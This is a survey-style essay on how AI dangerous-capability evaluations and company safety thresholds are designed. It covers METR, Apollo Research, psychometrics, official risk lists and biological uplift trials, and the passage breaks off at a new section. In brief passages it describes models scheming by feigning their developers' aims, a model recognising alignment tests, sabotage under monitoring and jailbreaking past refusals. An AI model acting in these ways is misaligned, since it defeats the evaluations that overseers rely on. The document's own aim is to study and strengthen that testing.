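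A score in hours does not tell a developer what it may do. METR broke that decision into four steps:

1. Risk tolerance: the developer decides what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. METR's example was less than 1% over the company's lifetime, which might mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. Ten independent risks of 0.1% add up to about 1%.
2. Threat model: the developer estimates how likely an agent with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. Together with the risk tolerance, this sets the highest acceptable score. METR had begun to investigate one part of the question, what an AI system would need to be able to do to acquire, pay for and maintain its own computing hardware at scale.
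3. Adjustment: the developer raises the measured score to allow for what may happen after the test. If it plans to train a larger model, it allows for the larger model's extra ability. If it plans to publish the weights, it allows for fine-tuning by strangers.
4. Comparison: the developer compares the adjusted score with the acceptable one and works out which safeguards, if any, the planned action requires.

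The same test result can lead to different outcomes depending on the adjustment. Suppose a model scores 1.7 hours and the threat model puts the limit at 8 hours. If the developer's staff estimate that the planned increase in scale will double the score and that better elicitation would double it again, the adjusted score is 6.8 hours and they can proceed. If they estimate instead that better elicitation would multiply the score by 2.5, the adjusted score is 8.5 hours and they need safeguards.

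METR put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a developer must be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, and the first round of runs doesn't provide that confidence. The developer should either repeat all the tasks until it is confident enough, with a statistical correction for choosing when to stop, or treat the model as above the threshold.

METR did not feel able to defend a general table matching scores to safeguards, but it offered one bound that it called very conservative. If an evaluator follows the protocol and the model scores below 1 hour, a catastrophe risk above 0.1% is unlikely, whether the developer stores, uses or releases the model, or trains a successor with up to four times the effective compute.

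The bound rests on METR's judgement about what dangerous projects demand, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. It also applies only to autonomous systems. A model that is very bad at long computer tasks could still give a terrorist good advice about chemistry, a danger that METR explicitly left to other tests. Nor can the bound be used to assess a model that scores two hours, so the developer of such a model would have to do its own threat modelling.

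### Who sets the threshold and writes the test

Because the early tests were so uncertain, METR advised developers to set cautious thresholds. It thought that when a model crossed one, the right response would often be to pause and build a better test before paying for safeguards that might be unnecessary. But METR recognized that the new test would determine whether work could resume, and that a company under intense pressure to resume could design it to get the result it wanted.

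Anthropic and Google DeepMind both left room for changing their tests. Anthropic could replace a test that it judged overly conservative. Google DeepMind could respond to a triggered warning by putting work on hold, or by adding measures such as "more precise early warning evaluations". A ban on changes would not be sensible, because a model may pass a test by repeating memorised answers, and the developer should then be able to replace the test. METR proposed that independent experts, and where possible the public, examine the new test and its results. Anthropic required its board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, so the decision is made above the team that wants to continue training but still inside the company.

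Critics also objected to where the companies had set their thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought that its critical thresholds seemed too high and that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the numbers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, also praised OpenAI for publicly fixing conditions in advance, but asked for lower thresholds. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's critical level in cybersecurity is to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects", without human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not know about.) A model that could do this for most software, but not all, would not meet that definition. It could still be critical under an alternative definition if it could plan and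 carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal.

OpenAI also does not separate the people who decide whether to release a model from the people who want to release it. Its Preparedness team designs the tests. Its leadership appoints the safety advisory group, can decide without that group, and makes the final decision unless the board reverses it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what people would have written in 2020 as grounds for a pause, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that companies should pause now because models have since done or nearly done these things. This argument is weaker because nobody made those commitments, and it is easy to choose imaginary triggers with hindsight. But companies do face a temptation to set each new threshold just beyond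 what the latest model can do. Publishing the thresholds helps a little, since outsiders can compare each version with the last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

The companies' main reply was that these documents were a beginning. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan (2023) told the US Senate that the company's policy could be a prototype for regulation. He also argued that the policy gave Anthropic a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because the company could not train more powerful models until it had solved them. This incentive works only if the company can't resume training more easily by changing the test. Karnofsky agreed that voluntary promises were not enough and wanted regulators to be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. OpenAI promised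 audits by qualified, independent third parties, at intervals that its own advisory group would set. The companies at Seoul agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals, the outside team that became METR, helped Anthropic write its safety policy, and Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise. The companies gained outside knowledge this way, but advisers have no power to hold a developer to its threshold.

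In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS tentatively suggested that companies state their safety thresholds as probabilities, which are harder to reinterpret than words. For example, a company might put a model at level 4 if its risk before safeguards exceeded 0.01% a year, and set the threshold for level 3 a hundred times lower. An auditor could then hold the company to a definite number, but would first have to turn a test score into a yearly probability of disaster. METR had been willing to defend such a conversion only for scores under an hour.

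## How Apollo Research defined a mature field of evaluation

Developers had tied their safeguards to test results before evaluators had agreed on what makes a result trustworthy. In January 2024, Apollo Research described what evaluators still had to achieve in its post *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. ("Evals" is short for "evaluations.") The post offers few solutions and mainly aims to get academics, companies, funders and lawmakers to work on the problem.

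### Scores that depend on the prompt

Apollo's main evidence was how much a score can change with the prompt. It cited Anthropic's formatting result and a more extreme one from 2023, in which Sclar and colleagues gave several widely used open models prompts that included a few solved examples. Small formatting changes to these prompts moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, enough to take a model from 80% to 4%. Another paper reported that models did better when the prompt promised a $300,000 tip.

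The record score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, kept changing for similar reasons. In late 2023 Google claimed the record for its new model, Gemini Ultra, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 with a technique called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. But GPT-4 scored higher when each model wrote out its reasoning 32 times and gave its most common answer. Days later Microsoft narrowly took the record with another prompting technique, Medprompt.

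A model that fails a dangerous-capability evaluation might pass it with a technique published the following week. Apollo concluded that evaluations were "much more an art than a science".

One reader commented that training a model on a moderate number of example questions would remove most of its sensitivity to prompts. The authors were not sure, and said they had not tried it much. They added that some users can prompt a model but not fine-tune it. Evaluators were sometimes limited in the same way, as ARC Evals had been with GPT-4.

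### Three stages of a field

Apollo compared evaluations with the tests manufacturers run on their products. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to see how the material wears, and they test aircraft materials for fatigue and for their behavior at different temperatures and humidities. Apollo wanted evaluations to become as dependable as these tests, and used the history of aviation to divide progress toward that goal into three stages.

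In a nascent field, people have few or no agreed standards and are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures. Apollo compared this to aviation at the start of the twentieth century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably.

In a maturing field, companies, auditors, academics and policymakers informally agree on good practice, though not firmly enough to base comprehensive laws on it. Apollo placed aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950, a period that includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944.

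A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and people know in advance what will follow from a given result. Apollo called such a field "ready for law", and thought aviation had reached this stage after about 1960.

By these dates, aviation took about half a century to mature. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also warns that safety evaluations take many years to develop and calibrate. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had less than a year to publish their thresholds. But American lawmakers passed the Air Commerce Act during aviation's middle stage, before the field had matured, so the comparison is a poor argument for having no law until the tests are ready.

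Apollo considered tests for dangerous capabilities very young, and evaluations of fairness and bias more mature. Fairness and bias researchers had been testing models for years, and had produced frameworks for audits and a voluntary standard for documenting models.

### What Apollo wanted researchers to find out

Apollo's first research question was whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity. Someone testing for violent language might collect the most obvious examples and miss a politely worded threat. Apollo suggested red teaming the definition by searching for cases that it misclassifies. The evaluator also has to decide whether her claim is about average or worst-case behavior. If an agent repairs a server in six of ten attempts, that is evidence of how it usually performs with one prompt, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform with the best possible prompt.

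Apollo's second question was how far anyone can trust the results. Evaluators might reword their questions, ask different questions about the same property, and check whether their procedure leaks the answers. They could also borrow statistical practices from other sciences, such as physicists' sometimes requiring a result to be five standard deviations away from chance. Apollo also wanted to know how much more capability fine-tuning reveals than prompting does, ideally as a general rule like the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it.

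One proposal was to measure how much optimization it takes to elicit a behavior. An evaluator would run the best available search method against the model and count the arithmetic operations used before the behavior first appeared. Apollo's example was 10^10 operations. That figure can only be an illustration, because a model with five billion weights uses about that many operations to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word). If an automated search tried 100,000 prompts on such a model before it succeeded, and each reply was 1,000 tokens long, the replies alone would take about 10^18 operations.

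Such a figure would help a developer compare prompting and fine-tuning on one scale and judge which attackers could afford to bring out the behavior. But it would only reflect the cost with methods known today, and someone might soon find a much cheaper one.

### Methods from medicine, metrology and psychology

Like Apollo, Weidinger and colleagues looked to older fields, drawing lessons from medicine and car safety as well as aviation. Drug companies test a drug in stages before it goes on sale. Afterwards, the companies, doctors and patients report bad reactions. Such reports helped researchers find cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. These findings led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for boys aged 12 to 17.

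An AI evaluator who worked this way would keep collecting evidence after release and use it to improve her tests. For instance, if users often misunderstood working code written by a model, she would start testing whether the code was readable. Weidinger and colleagues also wanted evaluators to revise what they measure. Work on car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on how well cars withstand crashes, and in Europe it came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. AI evaluators had hardly begun to look this far beyond the product. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and models interact.

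Metrology, the science of measurement, focuses more on the instrument. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do research, defines calibration as relating an instrument's output to reference standards. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised standard, with an uncertainty stated at each step. In AI testing, an evaluator could keep an old model whose scores she knows and run it through every new version of her test. If its score changes, something in the test has changed. Repetition alone would not reveal a fault such as a broken command line, which makes an agent fail every time, because repetition reduces random error but not systematic bias.

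*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, argues that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. Anthropic's 6x buffer is one such margin. Better measurement is difficult because evaluators have no equivalent of a standard kilogram. They can use an old model to check that a test gives consistent results, but nobody can certify how dangerous that model is.

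Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, measures qualities that nobody can observe directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) recommended its methods and used mazes to illustrate the difficulty of inferring ability from a score. A model that solves 80% of the mazes in a test may be good at mazes, or the mazes may have been easy. An evaluator can learn more by varying the size of the mazes and finding the largest the model reliably solves. She can then predict how it will do on a maze it has not seen.

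Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, models a subject's chance of success on a task as a curve. In a common version, the chance is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the subject's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the chance changes with the gap between them. A subject whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1 and the ability is two units higher than the difficulty, the chance is about 88%.

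### Where the analogies break down

Psychologists usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it wrong. This works well with a large and fairly stable population. AI models are few and change constantly, so Burden expected the estimates to shift too often to be useful. A test made for people may also measure something different in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the subject completes a pattern of symbols, and people who do well tend to be good at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Since the 1990s, computer programs have beaten most people at it, but they relied heavily on programmers to encode the puzzles and may be unable to do anything else.

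The aircraft analogy has a similar problem. A wing obeys the same physics in the laboratory as in the air, and engineers can test one design and rely on the result for years. Developers replace or retrain their models every few months, and Burden argued that even fine-tuning essentially produces a new system, so every evaluation must be repeated. A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. In March 2025, Apollo Research itself reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified alignment evaluations as tests.

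Aviation and medicine also have large numbers of flights and patients to learn from, so their methods suit AI harms that are common and survivable, such as misunderstood code. But evaluators cannot wait for a series of biological attacks to find out which test would have predicted them. At best, they can study near misses and smaller incidents.

One reader of Apollo's post noted that an aircraft maker wants to show that a plane can safely fly a certain distance, while someone testing for a dangerous capability often wants to show that a model cannot do something under any circumstances, which is much harder. Another reader added that planes are safe because their makers know what conditions the planes will fly in and keep them within those conditions. A few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what matters about a flight, but language models are used in situations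 that vary in far more ways. Testing ten values of each variable in every combination takes 10,000 tests for four variables and 10^20 for twenty.

Apollo Research replied that the equivalent claim for a plane would be statistical, for example that within a certain temperature range the wing material breaks once in ten million flight miles on average. It agreed that planes are simpler, but thought evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation in models, while accepting that this might be impossible. Evaluators can use the analogy as a standard to aim for, but it gives them very little reason to expect that they can reach it.

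People also try to beat the tests. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes a public challenge whose organisers found that entrants had an incentive to raise their safety score without building a safer system. The organisers revised the metric for the following year and concluded that evaluators should always assume an adversarial setting. Older industries face this problem too, as Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows.

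### Objections to the post

Some researchers thought Apollo was calling for a science that already existed. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), an issue of a specialist newsletter, applauded the initiative but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Weeks before Apollo's post, the newsletter's *2023 December “AI Evaluation” Digest* (2023) had said that cognitive and capability-oriented evaluations were now commonplace.

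Burden argued that July that AI researchers had mostly ignored over a century of work by cognitive scientists on how to test people and animals. He worried that "evals", which he saw as a narrow practice of finding faults through red teaming and benchmarks, would become the standard for all AI evaluation because large companies used them. Developers would then fix each fault by retraining the model, without knowing what else the retraining had changed.

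The complaint is partly fair. Apollo credited work on bias and benchmarking, and it urged evaluators to learn from other disciplines. But its first question was whether a test measures the right thing, and its post never mentions psychometrics, where researchers had been discussing that question since at least the 1950s. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) later found that several traditions of AI evaluation had developed in isolation and used conflicting terms. Burden's own proposals also need further work, since he concedes that many of the older methods cannot be applied directly to AI.

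Burden also objected to the term "dangerous capability". Writing malware, for example, is ordinary programming skill put to a harmful use. He wanted evaluators to study the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behavior. This is a good argument about AI systems acting on their own, but it is weaker when a person misuses a model, because that person already has the motive and needs only the skill.

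Interest in the older traditions has grown since. The *Conclusion* of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI presents evaluation as a measurement problem and builds on a century of psychometrics and educational testing. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop that brought experts together to develop tests of underlying capabilities.

Another complaint was that the post mixed capability tests with propensity tests. One reader thought it would have been clearer as a call for a science of capability evaluations, or of tests of whether models refuse dangerous actions. The authors admitted they had found the idea hard to scope and agreed that the field needed subcategories. They defended the broad title by arguing that evaluators need a reason to be confident in their results whichever kind of test they run.

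That is true, but the same method will not always suit both. Apollo's measure of optimization, for example, fits capability tests but shows little about what a model does in ordinary use.

Another reader thought the post put too much weight on building a field and too little on prediction, which he considered the real aim of science. The authors replied that they also wanted better prediction. In *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn later gave his highest praise to a paper that used benchmark scores to predict how larger models in the same family would perform.

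### Six questions for an evaluation

Apollo listed six questions that a mature field should be able to answer. They also work as a checklist for a single evaluation, such as the server repair test:

1. What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it? The script only checks whether a page loads after a restart, so the evaluator has to explain why that shows an ability to repair servers.
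2. How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? Apollo regarded a test with one prompt and no rewordings as having minimal coverage. The evaluator could vary the instructions and the fault.
3. How robust and general are the results? She could try another operating system, or a server with two faults at once.
4. Do repeated runs give consistent results? Another team would need the same version of the model, the same scaffold and the same limit of forty commands to find out.
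5. Does the evaluation support a statistical guarantee? Apollo's example was a bad outcome that is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict what future ones will do? If today's agent fails, the evaluator should be able to estimate whether its successor will pass.

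## Choosing which dangers to test for

Apollo Research asks how much of the range of possible inputs a test covers. Coverage also depends on which dangers the evaluator chooses to test for, and which routes to each danger. She can be thorough about one of these and ignore the others.

Suppose an evaluator writes 2,000 multiple-choice questions about growing dangerous viruses and puts each in ten wordings. Her 20,000 prompts cover the inputs well, but they test only one route, in which someone asks a chatbot for facts. They do not test whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment, run specialist software for designing proteins, or hack. A colleague writes one task for each of the nine dangerous capabilities on Shevlane's list. He covers far more dangers with nine prompts, but he tests each by only one route and in one wording. A model that fails his only hacking task may still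 be good at another kind of attack.

### From a threat model to a list of tasks

An evaluator can choose tests by starting with a threat model and asking what an AI system would have to do at each step. In its March 2024 protocol, METR was concerned with systems that carry out harmful projects on their own, though they might still hire or manipulate people to help. Such a system could do harm without escaping or having harmful goals of its own, because a criminal could steal the model's weights and set it to work.

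To keep running on rented machines and spread to others, an agent needs money, which it might steal by phishing. It also has to repair its machines when they fail, and it may try to improve its own software. METR had a task close to each of these steps: making a phishing site with a plausible address and login page, fixing a Linux server, modifying an agent's scaffold, and writing a worm that takes over a network.

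The threat model also affects the scoring. METR averaged an agent's success over repeated runs because most of its tasks were routine jobs that an agent would have to do reliably. An agent that succeeds at each job 90% of the time will complete 24 in a row about 8% of the time. For a task such as building a biological weapon, one success in many attempts might be enough. METR would have scored such a task differently, perhaps by giving the agent ten times the resources and letting it decide how to divide them among attempts.

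METR acknowledged that in practice its tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and measured something more like a general ability to do professional engineering and research. It expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be good at most kinds of computer work, in which case a general test would give warning however the models might cause harm. But if a model is excellent at deceiving people and mediocre at programming, an average score across both skills will hide the danger. METR wanted separate scores for such skills, but that would have required many more tasks, and it had only one or two at the two hardest levels.

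### What METR's protocol would miss

METR listed several dangers that its protocol would not catch:

- A model with superhuman ability in a narrow scientific field could make new kinds of weapon possible.
- A model that gives good technical advice could greatly increase the number of people able to create an engineered pandemic.
- A model that makes convincing deepfakes could leave people less able to tell what is true.
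- Models could spread stereotypes, deepen social divisions, or hold back moral progress by reinforcing the views people already have.

METR also described two models that could be very dangerous and still score low. One is extraordinarily persuasive but not very competent with computers, and the other knows nothing about software engineering but is very good at everything else.

In the pandemic example, the person asking for advice does the laboratory work and fixes his own computer, so the model's score on long computer tasks has little bearing on how much its advice helps him.

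### Why a longer list is not enough

Evaluators could add tests for everything on METR's list and still miss dangers, because they are unsure how the harms would come about. For instance, METR did not know whether an AI system would have to automate all of AI research to double the pace of progress, or whether a few narrow skills would be enough. An evaluator who assumes that full automation is necessary may be reassured when a model fails to complete a research project, even if the model already has the narrow skills that matter. METR also left open who could steal an advanced agent and get it working, how quickly society would respond to a rogue agent, and what an agent would need to sabotage its developer while being monitored.

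New abilities also create new routes to old dangers. METR expected people to discover many new risks, and unexpected obstacles to them, once they had time to try each new generation of models. In October 2026, AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The makers of such a tool may restrict access to keep it safe, but this protects much less if a coding agent can make a working copy from the scientific paper. An evaluator who only asks models questions about biology would miss this route, because it depends on programming.

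Even with the right list of dangers, an evaluator may test the wrong version of the model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 review of developers' practices, recommended that developers test during training because someone might steal the weights. It recommended testing again before using the model internally, because the model might be scheming, meaning that it pretends to share the developers' aims in order to gain power. It also recommended testing for misuse before public release, but a developer that tests only then has already run the risks of theft and scheming.

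A company may also have versions of its models that it never tests. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argued that companies underestimated their models' risks because they did not train and test versions specialised in a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and he found limited evidence that it had followed through. He added in a comment that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and do not seem to test those either. He relied on what the companies had published, so he could have missed tests that they kept private.

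### Official lists in Europe and Britain

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including through advice that makes such weapons easier to obtain.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
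- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those who follow the Code comply with the EU's AI Act.

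Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code gives examples to consider, from major accidents to the concentration of power. They write scenarios for each risk they identify, much as METR wrote threat models. Their tests must include open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This requirement is sensible because any list of risks has limits, but a developer could meet it with very little exploration. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but does not specify how much of that time should go to open-ended work. The rules are also stricter for the four named risks. Developers must define measurable levels of capability for each of them, but may use other criteria for a risk they identify themselves if such levels do not suit it.

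The Code only partly deals with untested internal versions. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office about versions they use internally as well as those they sell. They must also run lighter tests throughout development, but they can leave the full assessment until shortly before the model goes on the market. Outside evaluators who monitor the model once it is on the market are entitled to access the most capable version on sale and the same version with the fewest safeguards, but not a more capable one the company keeps for itself. A company could therefore use a stronger version internally without any outsider testing it. METR has since tested some companies' internal models, but only because those companies agreed.

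The British government's list is broader in some areas. AISI works on cyber misuse, science with both beneficial and harmful uses, and criminal misuse, and says that the list may change. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* adds autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI works on criminal misuse with serious-crime experts inside government. The researchers first ask what AI can add to a criminal's methods now and may add later. They then identify the stages of a crime where it would help most, and test models on the abilities those stages need.

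AISI has tested models in several of these areas. According to its review of the year, by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, and published a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. In June 2026, it released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The questions reflect how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

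### Having models write the tests

People write tests slowly, and only for abilities they have thought of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model, the "scientist", to test another, the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short program with instructions and a scoring method. It discards proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and a script or a model scores the answers. The method records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

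With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics and legal texts. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues, but failed to change "dog" to "cat" in a task that also asked it to reverse the order of the words in a sentence and capitalise each one. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks mostly agreed with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the two differed, the automatic marks tended to be slightly higher.

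About one in five proposals was still new when the search ended, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could do. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject. An evaluator who used only one scientist could miss tasks that another would have found.

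The method has further limits when used to find dangerous capabilities. Lu and colleagues tested single written exchanges, so they could not find abilities that appear only when an agent works through many steps. The automatic scoring was least reliable on very difficult tasks, where evaluators would expect to find many of the abilities that worry them. The system also searches for interesting tasks rather than harmful ones, so people still need threat models to decide which discoveries matter. Lu and colleagues recommended using the system alongside existing safety tests.

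Other systems start from a subject that people have chosen. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a model divided mathematics into 78 capabilities and wrote more than 8,500 tasks for them. To save time, the system tests a model on some of the capabilities and uses the results to estimate its scores on all of them. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), human experts wrote seven example scenarios for each of 16 kinds of unsafe agent behaviour. A model used these examples to generate new ones, giving 1,072 scenarios in total, and people checked a sample. These systems can cover a chosen field in much more detail, but they will not find a danger outside it.

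Generated tests can also reveal gaps in an existing set. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited three benchmarks that check whether AI agents use tools such as email and payment systems safely. These are propensity tests, which measure whether an agent does something harmful during ordinary work, such as sending money to an out-of-date account number without checking.

First, a model read each benchmark case in which the agent did something unsafe and wrote a rule that would have prevented it. The researchers reduced these rules to a short set that made the agent safe on every benchmark case. Then another model worked out sequences of tool use that could go wrong and turned them into 500 new cases, varying the user's job, urgency and willingness to let the agent decide. The researchers ran the agent on these cases with the rules in its instructions. If it still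 did something unsafe, they counted the case as one the benchmark did not cover.

More than 20% of the new cases remained unsafe. Chen and colleagues found more unsafe cases as they generated more tests, and they do not claim that the process would ever find them all. Some of these failures may instead have occurred because the small, cheap models used in the main experiments had a suitable rule but failed to apply it in a new situation. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat passing one of these benchmarks as evidence of safety in situations it doesn't cover.

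### Where tests are still scarce

Some dangers have far more tests than others. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used or recent benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU Code. The table lists some of their counts alongside the tests that the 2024 review found at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

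| Danger | Questions in six general benchmarks (Prandi and colleagues) | Developers' own tests in 2024 (*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and other weapons of mass destruction | 17 | All four developers, though Google DeepMind's were still in development |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | All four developers |
| Manipulation | 642 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| AI research | 0 | None listed as a separate area |

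Tests of AI research ability existed despite the zero in the count. METR's tasks in 2024, for example, included replicating machine-learning papers. Prandi and colleagues chose general benchmarks such as MMLU and the bias test BBQ. They excluded coding benchmarks and did not include SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic already used. The counts are better evidence that developers can't rely on general benchmarks to cover these dangers than that no tests for them existed.

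Counting questions can also make coverage look better than it is. Prandi and colleagues assigned 88.2% of the questions to the risk of harmful manipulation, because they treated false statements and social bias as part of that risk. They counted a wrong answer to a factual MMLU question as a false statement. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

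By September 2026, public tests existed for all four of the EU's named risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. It has no separate category for AI research, which the EU Code treats as one possible source of loss of control.

Several tests of the same danger may also share a weakness. In 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. All three companies could miss an attack skill that such exercises do not require. Outsiders could at least examine the public exercises, but the companies published so little about their biology tests that outsiders could not tell how much those tests overlapped.

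## Building tasks that stand for real dangers

After choosing a danger, an evaluator has to turn it into a task a model can attempt. She can rarely test the real act. Releasing a virus or breaking into a power company's network is a crime, some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapon is classified, and a full rehearsal could take so long that the developer replaces the model before it ends. So she uses a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task meant to stand for the real one.

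How well a proxy task stands for a real danger is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A proxy may leave out something the real act requires, as a written exam in surgery leaves out steady hands, so a model that passes may be unable to do the real thing. A proxy may also demand something the real act does not require, such as finishing in an afternoon, so a model that fails may still be dangerous. The second fault is worse in a test meant to rule out a danger, because it produces false negatives.

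### From written questions to the laboratory

Evaluators have tried a wider range of proxies in biology than in any other field. Some of their tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

| Kind of test | What it takes | What a result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Experts to write and check them; a new model can then take the test cheaply | Whether the model knows the answer once someone has framed the problem |
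| Simulated tasks on a computer | A working practice environment and skilled people to compare with | Whether an agent can carry out the steps that happen on a screen |
| Uplift trials on paper | Vetted participants, expert graders and tight security | Whether people write better answers or plans with a model |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | Equipment, ethics approval and weeks of each participant's time | Whether people do the physical work better with a model |

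A laboratory trial can cost less than a question set. METR (2026) published the lessons that one organiser drew from a 2025 laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million. He estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions, cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another question set, cost $2.9 million. Question sets can be reused, but models now beat most of them within months. He thought good staff were harder to find than money, since the trial had taken four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

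### The uplift studies of early 2024

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published an uplift trial that involved no laboratory work. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) had researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams each also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

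Four experts scored the plans' biology from 1 to 9, and four others scored the operation on the same scale. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean so that strong logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. A plan scoring 1 and 9 gets √(1 × 9) = 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point gap was well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.64), and no plan was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

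With four unaided teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. A team's make-up also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams, all with models. Two of these knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all fifteen teams. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and scored highest, but the researchers attributed this to its careful reading of published papers, and fewer experts had graded its plan. One of the two models used in the study refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured how well ordinary researchers could get past refusals.

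OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial that tested individuals instead of teams. Of the 100 participants, half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from having an idea to releasing a weapon. Each task concerned a different organism so that nobody could combine the answers into a single recipe. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

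With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither rise was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was the right standard, because conventional tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, not missed dangers. It also could not say how large a rise would be dangerous.

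The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but the comparison is not fair because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing. The students spent some of their time trying to get around the ordinary version's safeguards.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both organisations might have overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, but it had only tested whether they help people write a plan. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit. Its staff had been surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, yet bioterrorism remained rare, and they suspected that the more likely obstacles were laboratory access and skills, which a trial on paper does not test.

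### Virology questions

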